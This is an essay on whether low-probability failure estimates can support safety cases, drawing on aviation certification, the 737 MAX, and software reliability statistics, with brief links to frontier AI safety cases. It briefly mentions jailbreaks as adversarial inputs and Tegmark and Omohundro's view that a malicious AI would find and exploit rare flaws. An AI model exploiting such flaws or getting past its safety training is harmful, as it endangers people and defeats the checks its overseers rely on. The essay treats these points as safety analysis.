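# Whether low-probability estimates can support safety cases without formal proof

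## What a safety case, a proof and a low-probability estimate each claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and AI developers have recently started writing them for their most capable models. Some of these systems must almost never fail. The usual target for the probability of a catastrophic failure in an airliner, for instance, is about one in a billion per flight hour, which makes such failures too rare to observe before the aircraft carries passengers.

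A safety case can support such a target mainly with a mathematical proof or a low-probability estimate. A proof can rule out the failure if the proof's assumptions hold. An estimate quantifies the chance of a failure too rare to show up in a practical number of tests. Proof is often infeasible, because the system is too complicated or because nobody can state exactly what it must not do. The safety case then has to rely mainly on the estimate, and engineers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about whether an estimate can provide that support.

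### Where numbers and proofs enter

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In several other industries at the time, developers showed that a product was safe by showing that it followed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave developers little reason to think through the dangers of their own systems. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

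*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments split each objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The paper's sketch for a widely available AI model sets as its objective a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year (one in ten million) of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultations, reports from outside testers who attack the system, and a forecast of how much future improvements will add. None of this measures a rate of one in ten million per year, so the argument has to connect the evidence to the objective. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it.

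A probability can appear at the top of a safety case as a target or at the bottom as evidence. A target is easy to state, but someone has to justify a number used as evidence. A proof also belongs at the bottom. For example, a reactor's safety case might contain a proof that the shutdown software always sends its signal when the temperature passes a limit, while other evidence covers the sensor, the wiring and the choice of limit. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases in particular rely too heavily on tests at the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many.

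### Two forms of claim

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do, for every input the proof covers. According to Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, it requires a formal version of the claim, a formal description of the software, and a proof connecting them that a software tool generates or checks. The checking is the dependable part, because a proof checker is a small program that rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann therefore argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it hardly matters if an AI model makes things up while writing a proof, since the model has to try again when the checker rejects it.

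The claim behind a proof and the claim behind an estimate have different shapes:

- Proof: for every input x in the set X, the output M(x) meets the specification.
- Estimate: when inputs x come from the distribution D, the output M(x) breaks the specification with probability below p.

For a safety case, D has to represent the operating distribution, the mix of situations or inputs that the system encounters in real use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) includes a distribution in its definition of the problem. A model's probability of failure is undefined without one.

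The dependence on D is easy to underrate for software. Code does not wear out. Rushby notes that a fault causes a failure every time circumstances activate it, so the only randomness is in how often those circumstances arise. The same program can therefore be very reliable for one customer and very unreliable for another. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of input values switches it on, and the software then stops doing its critical job until the mode is off. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no such input. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the customer's inputs match the supplier's records in every other respect.

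A proof over all inputs would have had to account for the maintenance mode, and it would hold regardless of how often each input occurred. This matters most when someone chooses the inputs deliberately, because an attacker who finds the one bad input in a trillion can send it every time. Wu and Hilton give the familiar example of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model past its safety training.

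*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that drew on a meeting of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, describes formal verification as a complete guarantee given specified assumptions. A proof shows only that the system meets its specification, which the agenda calls verification. The agenda separates this from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society.

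### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system goes through n trials without failing. Assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, the clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Taking 5% as the point where luck stops being a believable explanation, the largest p still in play solves

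(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This value is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, meaning that the method used to calculate it gives a correct ceiling in a stated share of cases, here 95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever the literature reports zero complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. If none of the first 100 patients die from an operation, its long-run death rate could still be 3%.

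For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, they need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with a single unit, or 342 years with a thousand units running in parallel.

Switching to Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence, does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who begins with no opinion. For that assessor, the chance that a program survives another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another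 billion. An assessor can have strong confidence after a short test only if they had it before the test. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe from the outset that the median is a million.

All of this depends on assumptions about the trials. Ladkin requires that past and future inputs have the same distribution, that somebody detects and records every failure, and that there are no hidden influences. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The tests may also not be independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that they are. If the software might be free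 of faults, further tests without failures never lower the assessor's confidence in the bound, though they raise it less than independent tests would. If that possibility is ruled out, a long enough run without failures can eventually lower confidence, presumably because it suggests that the tests are repeating one another.

Faster computers have eased the shortage of testing hours by letting engineers run very long tests in simulation. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the simulated test set-up is faithful and whether the program that checks the outputs can recognise a wrong one.

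### Four origins of low numbers

Low failure probabilities come from counting, extrapolation, multiplication or expert judgement, and a published figure often mixes them.

Counting failures is the easiest method to trust, but it can't support probabilities as low as the other methods can. Rushby puts the lowest failure probability that software testing can practically support at about 10⁻⁴, provided that the testers choose cases with the same probabilities as real operation. Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed limit, though others have attributed one to them, because how far testing can go depends on the system and the budget. Counts from large fleets can support lower probabilities. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Unlike a test count, a fleet count isn't available to reviewers until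 the system is in service and the public has borne the risk.

Extrapolation starts from milder or more common events and extends the pattern to the rare one. It works well for a beam, where strain rises with load and a margin of strength protects against both. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software has no such smooth pattern, because odd combinations of events trigger its failures. Engineers can instead extrapolate from the debugging record, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In the test data of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the mean had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. Engineers can check the model behind such estimates against the next few failures before using it, but its accuracy a thousand times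 further out remains unknown.

The easiest way to get a very low failure estimate is to multiply the failure probabilities of a system's parts. This assumes the parts are independent, meaning that one part's failure does not make another's more likely. If three teams write three versions of a program, and each version fails on one input in 1,000, multiplication predicts that all three will fail together on one input in a billion. Rushby calls this naive, and both experiments and theory support him. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000, but all three fail together on one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often as predicted, even though no team has copied another's mistake. Common-cause failures,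 in which one event or error defeats several safeguards at once, make joint failure more likely still. Independence is also hard to check before the system is used, because joint failures rare enough to be useful in a safety case are too rare to measure.

A statistical method can also assume independence implicitly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses a technique that splits a network's internal activity into two uncorrelated components and recombines them as if they were independent. Uncorrelated components can still have a nonlinear relationship, so the estimate can be biased.

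Expert judgement fills whatever gaps remain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect it to keep an important role because much of the uncertainty about software comes from lack of knowledge. Experts often rely on the developer's track record, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how little confidence that justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no earlier opinion should give the next success a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. A reviewer can ask experts for their reasons before the system is in use, and can test their record on more common failures, but can't test the very low estimate itself.

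### Chance and ignorance

A figure such as "one failure in 10,000 demands" describes chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about the figure itself comes from ignorance and is called epistemic uncertainty. Rushby explains the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows the coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and no amount of study changes that, but each toss reduces doubt about whether the coin is fair. Littlewood and Strigini wanted safety claims to state both kinds of uncertainty, as a failure rate and a level of confidence in it, and said this would be the main change if they rewrote their 1993 paper. The possibility of an argument error, a mistake in the model or calculation behind an estimate, is epistemic and is not included in the estimate itself.

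Proof has a place in the same scheme. Bev Littlewood suggested that an assessor might treat critical software as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long it runs, and attach a probability to that. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so

P(failure on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect).

An assessor who gives a verified program a 99.9% chance of being perfect, and pessimistically assumes that an imperfect one always fails, can claim a failure probability no lower than one in 1,000. If the assessor also has good grounds to believe that an imperfect version would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the two probabilities lowers the claim to one in ten million. Rushby warns that the two beliefs may not be independent, because the kind of imperfection affects how often it causes a failure.

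When a simple monitor watches over a complicated main program, the idea also lets engineers multiply the probability that the main program fails by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because the two are conditionally independent. They still may not multiply the two programs' failure rates.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the possibility of fault-free software also affects long-run confidence. If software has passed every demand so far, an assessor can justify less confidence that it will survive future demands as their number grows, but this confidence levels off at the most pessimistic probability that the software has no faults. A single observed failure removes this lower limit, and confidence over an unlimited future falls to zero.

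### Three positions

One view is that a low-probability estimate can support a safety case if it is done well. Littlewood and Strigini hold a demanding version of this view, in which an estimate is sufficient only to the extent that evidence supports it. They think uncertainty should be expressed as probabilities, and they see a benefit in calculations that reveal weak grounds for confidence before deployment. In 1993 they concluded that no method then available could validate the most extreme targets for complex software.

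In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only formal proof is adequate when human extinction is at stake. Without a proof of safety, they say, a malicious AI more capable than people will very likely find a flaw, however rarely it appears in ordinary use. No AI, however capable, can prove a falsehood. They accept that neural networks look too messy to verify, so they would have AI write verifiable programs instead, on hardware that runs only code with a proof. Because safety is hard to specify formally, they propose starting with easier targets than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a guarantee that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. Littlewood and Strigini had already raised a related objection, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. *The Singapore Consensus* judged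 in 2025 that neither formal proof nor quantitative bounds could yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI models.

Some practitioners distrust very low probability estimates, whoever produces them. Littlewood and Strigini report that colleagues they respect regard the demand for such figures as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion", and would rather insist on better engineering practice without quantifying the result. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one practice better than another already implies that accidents will be rarer under it, which is a claim about probability. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' objection to very low figures, because an engineer can have good reason to think one practice safer than another without having any idea whether either achieves one failure in a billion hours.

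## Airliners: how one failure in a billion flight hours became an accepted target

The target of one in a billion grew out of work in the 1960s, when British regulators had to decide whether Concorde was safe enough to carry passengers. Earlier rules had specified what designers must build. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives the example of an early code that required guards on chain sprockets so that a chain could not jam. Such rules suited aircraft with simple, separate systems, but they suited automatic landing equipment and Concorde much less well because so many of their systems depended on one another. Regulators began instead to limit how often a system could fail dangerously, and left designers to show that their systems met the limit.

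### From an accident record to a number

An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the derivation. The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft in the United States, and this advisory circular, numbered AC 25.1309-1B, describes how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The British regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and decided that a new design should do no worse. That gave all the systems together a limit of one severe accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (ways in which its systems could fail and bring it down) and gave each an equal share:

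10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The division by 100 was a convenience, because without it nobody could say whether an aircraft met the limit until someone had analysed all its systems together. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, says that regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

This step doesn't assume that the conditions are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 conditions occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however they are related, so if each has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the combined probability is at most 10⁻⁷. But the list has to be complete and the count of 100 roughly right. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, could have three times the intended risk, and the sum leaves out any condition that nobody thought of.

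Vincent starts from a different accident rate. He writes that there were roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and that a tenth of them were related to systems, or about four per ten million hours. He says regulators chose one per ten million hours to improve on that rate. The target was therefore a fourfold improvement in his account, rather than a way to hold new aircraft to the existing standard, as in the other. The accident record evidently determined little more than the target's order of magnitude.

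### Severity classes

The FAA matches the allowed probability of each failure condition to its severity:

| Class | Typical effect | Probability term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
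| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Because failure rates for components are rarely precise, the FAA may interpret "about" to allow a result up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. The agency's first version, *System Design Analysis* (1982), had only three probability classes but already put "extremely improbable" at 10⁻⁹.

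An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. The numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour doesn't match this description perfectly. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours, and a single condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times, which roughly fits. But a hundred conditions at the limit would be expected to cause 30 catastrophes. Presumably most conditions on a real aircraft are far below the limit. The FAA adds that the figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and are only for judging hazards that can be controlled statistically.

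An engineer must use judgement to choose the severity class before doing any of this arithmetic. The class determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Minor conditions need no numerical analysis, and for major ones a good service history on similar equipment is usually enough. Catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis that combines numbers with engineering argument.

### Multiplying redundant channels

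Since testing to 10⁻⁹ would take three billion hours without a failure, engineers multiply instead. Suppose that an aircraft cannot be steered without hydraulic power, that three separate hydraulic systems supply it, and that each has a 10⁻³ chance of failing during an hour's flight. A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath. In this one, total loss of hydraulic power sits at the top, above an "and" gate, because all three systems have to fail:

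10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

About 3,000 hours of bench testing without a failure, which takes a few months, would support the figure for each system with 95% confidence. Those tests would then appear to support a claim about a billion hours.

Now add one event that disables all three systems at once, such as an exploding engine whose fragments cut every pipe, and give it a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour. It enters through an "or" gate, because it is sufficient by itself:

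10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is now about 1,000 times the target, and the common cause accounts for 99.9% of it. If better pumps made each system ten times more reliable, the product would fall to 10⁻¹², but the total would hardly change. Adding a fourth system would help just as little if the same explosion cut its pipes. The engineers have to make the common cause about as rare as one in a billion hours, and it has no independent parts whose probabilities they could multiply to reach that figure.

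The two best-known examples come from *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a study of redundancy by the sociologist John Downer. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments severed all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid reservoir. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The crew restarted them after descending out of the cloud. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

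Redundant systems also need a mechanism that detects when a channel has failed and switches to another, and that mechanism can't have endless backups of its own. According to a 1993 report to the FAA, which Downer quotes, some of these mechanisms are single points of failure and "just have to work correctly".

Hidden failures weaken the multiplication in another way. A backup valve that sits unused may have been broken for months. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed can reach one in 1,000 just before a check. If the main valve also fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of losing both is then 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the airline checks the backup only every 10,000 hours, that chance is ten times higher. A low-probability estimate for an airliner therefore depends partly on the maintenance schedule.

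The FAA acknowledged in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanied the new circular, that its regulations had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such arrangements where practical and limit the risk from those that remain. According to Downer, the FAA had raised a similar concern in 1995, when it criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its backup part could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure from disaster.

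### Rules that no calculation can override

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part or connection may fail during any flight, whatever the probability, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer can't avoid this rule by showing that a bolt breaks only once in a trillion hours. The JAA, a European regulatory body, wrote that a service record showing a failure has not yet happened "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

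If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. In the fault tree above, the three hydraulic systems therefore count as one until the manufacturer shows that nothing plausible disables them together. The manufacturer has to look for shared causes such as fires, leaking fluids, faulty sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

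There is an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that they simply would not occur. The FAA forbids the use of probabilities in making this judgement, so the system's most confident claims rest on no number. Such judgements have been wrong. According to Downer, the industry had dismissed the loss of all three hydraulic systems on the DC-10 in almost exactly the words of this exception.

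Where the FAA allows numerical estimates, meeting the target is some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour doesn't settle whether the design complies. The agency has held since 1982 that numerical tools should complement engineering judgement, not replace it. Regulators also left software errors out of the numerical method because they saw no feasible way to estimate how many remain.

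The calculations also leave out crew errors, because the FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign them probabilities. If the warning signs are recognisable and the required actions don't overload the crew, an analyst may assume that the pilots respond correctly, which amounts to giving them a failure probability of zero in a fault tree.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reading indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

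On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major in its safety assessment. That classification set the limit at 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹, as the table above shows. The single-failure rule did not apply either, because it covers only catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, however reliable that sensor was.

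The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, promptly trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and use a memorised procedure if the trouble continued. Boeing's engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In flight, such a fault also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once.

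If unwanted MCAS activation occurred at the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the loss of the aircraft had to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, then roughly no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover. Nobody had evidence for such a low failure rate. A faulty sensor is known to have triggered MCAS on three airline flights before the grounding, and two of them crashed. On the other, the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

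The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. The committee also revealed an FAA analysis from December 2018, after the first crash, which estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

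Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but had proved wrong. They found that, because of those assumptions, reliance on a single sensor had seemed appropriate and had met the certification requirements. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing's submissions to the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed about MCAS's role but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

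Boeing could have calculated the sensor's failure rate correctly and still misjudged the danger. A formal proof of the MCAS code probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the software did what its specification required when it received a false reading. Catching the error would have required a specification that covered false readings and made realistic demands on the crew.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome the push. Congress also told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA did this in its 2024 circular. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA still lets them assume a correct response once they have checked that pilots will recognise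 the signs and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

### Why airliners rarely crash

Flying is nevertheless very safe. In 1929 there was roughly one fatal commercial accident for every million miles flown, according to *Close Calls*, an LSE Blogs review of a book on airline safety. At a cruising speed of about 100 miles an hour, that is one every 10,000 hours. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts a little over two hours, that is about one every 13 million hours. Annual figures vary widely because there are so few accidents. In 2025 a single crash, of an Air India Boeing 787, killed 260 people.

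Death rates averaged over longer periods fluctuate less. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The 2024 accident rate, which covers every cause from storms to pilot error, is below the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the British regulators allowed for system failures alone. Service experience therefore supports the overall limit, but it can't confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single failure condition, because the world's airlines would need more than 30 years at 2024 traffic levels to fly three billion hours, and they fly many different types of aircraft.

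Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, finds even this degree of agreement puzzling. The calculations depend on tests and models, which always differ from real flying in ways that engineers may not have noticed. Engineers test an engine against bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed. Small mismatches hardly matter for a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, but any of them could be decisive for one that may fail once in a billion. The calculations therefore ought not to work, yet Downer accepts that the service record has confirmed them for most modern airliners.

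His explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2023) is that the industry gets its reliability from three sources other than the calculations. First, airliners have flown so many hours that rare problems have had time to appear. Second, manufacturers change their designs slowly, so experience with older designs remains relevant. They waited until military aircraft had used computerised flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. Third, the industry investigates its accidents exhaustively and corrects what it finds. After two crashes of the de Havilland Comet in the 1950s, investigators found that the metal was cracking at the corners of its square windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

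Downer argues that regulators predict a new airliner's reliability from the record of similar airliners, much as an army predicts a rifle's from the record of similar rifles. The formal calculation, however, treats the reliability figure as a property of the design. He concludes that success with airliners gives no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors, which are fewer and more varied.

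His main counterexample is Concorde, which departed radically from earlier designs. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, in about 50,000 flights by his count, and he concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is too little evidence for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5 to 110 crashes per million flights, and a rate at the low end would not have stood out among ordinary jets of the time. Concorde also flew far too little for anyone to check the one-in-a-billion standard that its own certification had inspired.

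The Boeing 787 provides better evidence for Downer's view. Its large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners in that role. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days, and one caught fire. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events that early would have been about one in 20,000. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers fully justify the assumptions and data in safety assessments for new technology, and the FAA says its 2024 circular contains the guidance.

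Defenders of the calculations can point out that the aircraft with the excellent record are the ones that went through them. Vincent calls the method successful, though he describes it as a set of qualitative processes supported by numbers. To build a fault tree, engineers have to list the ways an aircraft could crash and look for shared causes, which can improve a design even if the final number is unreliable. Automatic landing is also some evidence against Downer's argument. It was a new and complex function in the 1960s, with little service history, and regulators used numerical analysis to decide whether it was safe.

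The two explanations are hard to separate because nearly every modern airliner has had both the calculations and the long experience. The FAA's figures have stayed the same since the Concorde programme while the risk to passengers has fallen about fortyfold, so a constant target can't be the whole explanation. Some of the fall came from airlines replacing older aircraft with ones that met the target, and some from better training, navigation and air traffic control, which have little to do with either explanation. Even so, Downer seems right about the very low numbers. Calculation can rule out obvious weak points in a design, but confidence that there are no obscure ones comes mostly from decades of flying similar aircraft.

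His theory has its own weakness, because "similar" is hard to define in advance. He notes that many aviation engineers regard composite airframes as a radical innovation, but he doesn't count them as one. A long record can also hide the importance of a small change. The 737 MAX descended from an aircraft that entered service in the 1960s, and few designs had a longer record. Boeing drew on that history when it assumed that pilots would handle an MCAS failure like a familiar fault in the tail.

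Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees them as one sign of a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He sees another in the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he argues that the habits behind airliner reliability, such as turning down attractive innovations and paying for long investigations, depend on judgements that regulators can't fully write into rules. If so, a manufacturer could let those habits lapse without changing any figure in its fault trees. Vincent notes that no systematic process currently checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain valid throughout an aircraft's life. He proposes continuously testing those assumptions against data that modern aircraft transmit,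 instead of returning to them only after an accident.

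## Flight software: why no failure rate is demanded

Software is hard to include in the calculations behind the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Fault trees multiply the failure rates of parts, but software does not wear out as pumps and valves do. It fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. The FAA's 2024 circular calls such a mistake an error, and specifies that errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

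Such a mistake causes a failure only when a particular input exposes it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how rare the bad inputs would have to be. Digital flight controls read their inputs ten or more times a second. If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and the software handles K inputs an hour, then over t hours

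P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ Ktp.

A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second involves 360,000 inputs. To keep the chance of failure on that flight below one in a billion, p has to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one bad input in 360 trillion.

### Testing and debugging

Software that only just met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure, depending on how many copies they ran at once:

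| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing budgets rarely cover more than ten copies of such a system. The copies would also need different inputs, because identical programs fail on the same inputs. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

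Developers can try to do better by using the debugging record. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the failures programmers find and fix, then uses it to estimate the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted curve implied that each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. If that pattern continued, programmers would reach the flight-control target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that they would wait about 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

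So even a perfectly accurate growth model would not save enough time to matter, and nobody could check that the curve kept its shape over such a long period. This is because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first and leaves those that seldom cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and most growth models either leave this out or average over it. To be sure that the last repair did no harm, an engineer has to run the program for a long time without a failure, which is the test that the model was supposed to replace.

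### Several versions of the same program

Aircraft designers get very low failure rates for hydraulics by installing three systems and multiplying their failure probabilities. The equivalent for software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose three versions run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The vote fails when at least two are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a failed vote is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ over an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without the independence assumption, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

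The difficulty is easiest to see with two versions, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + [P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)].

Testers can estimate the product from a moderate number of tests of each version. The part in brackets is zero if the versions fail independently, but the only direct way to check this is to count joint failures. If the whole system must fail less than once in a billion hours, any two versions must fail together less often than that, so measuring their joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

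A shorter test can be misleading. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and that joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably produce no joint failure. An assessor who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

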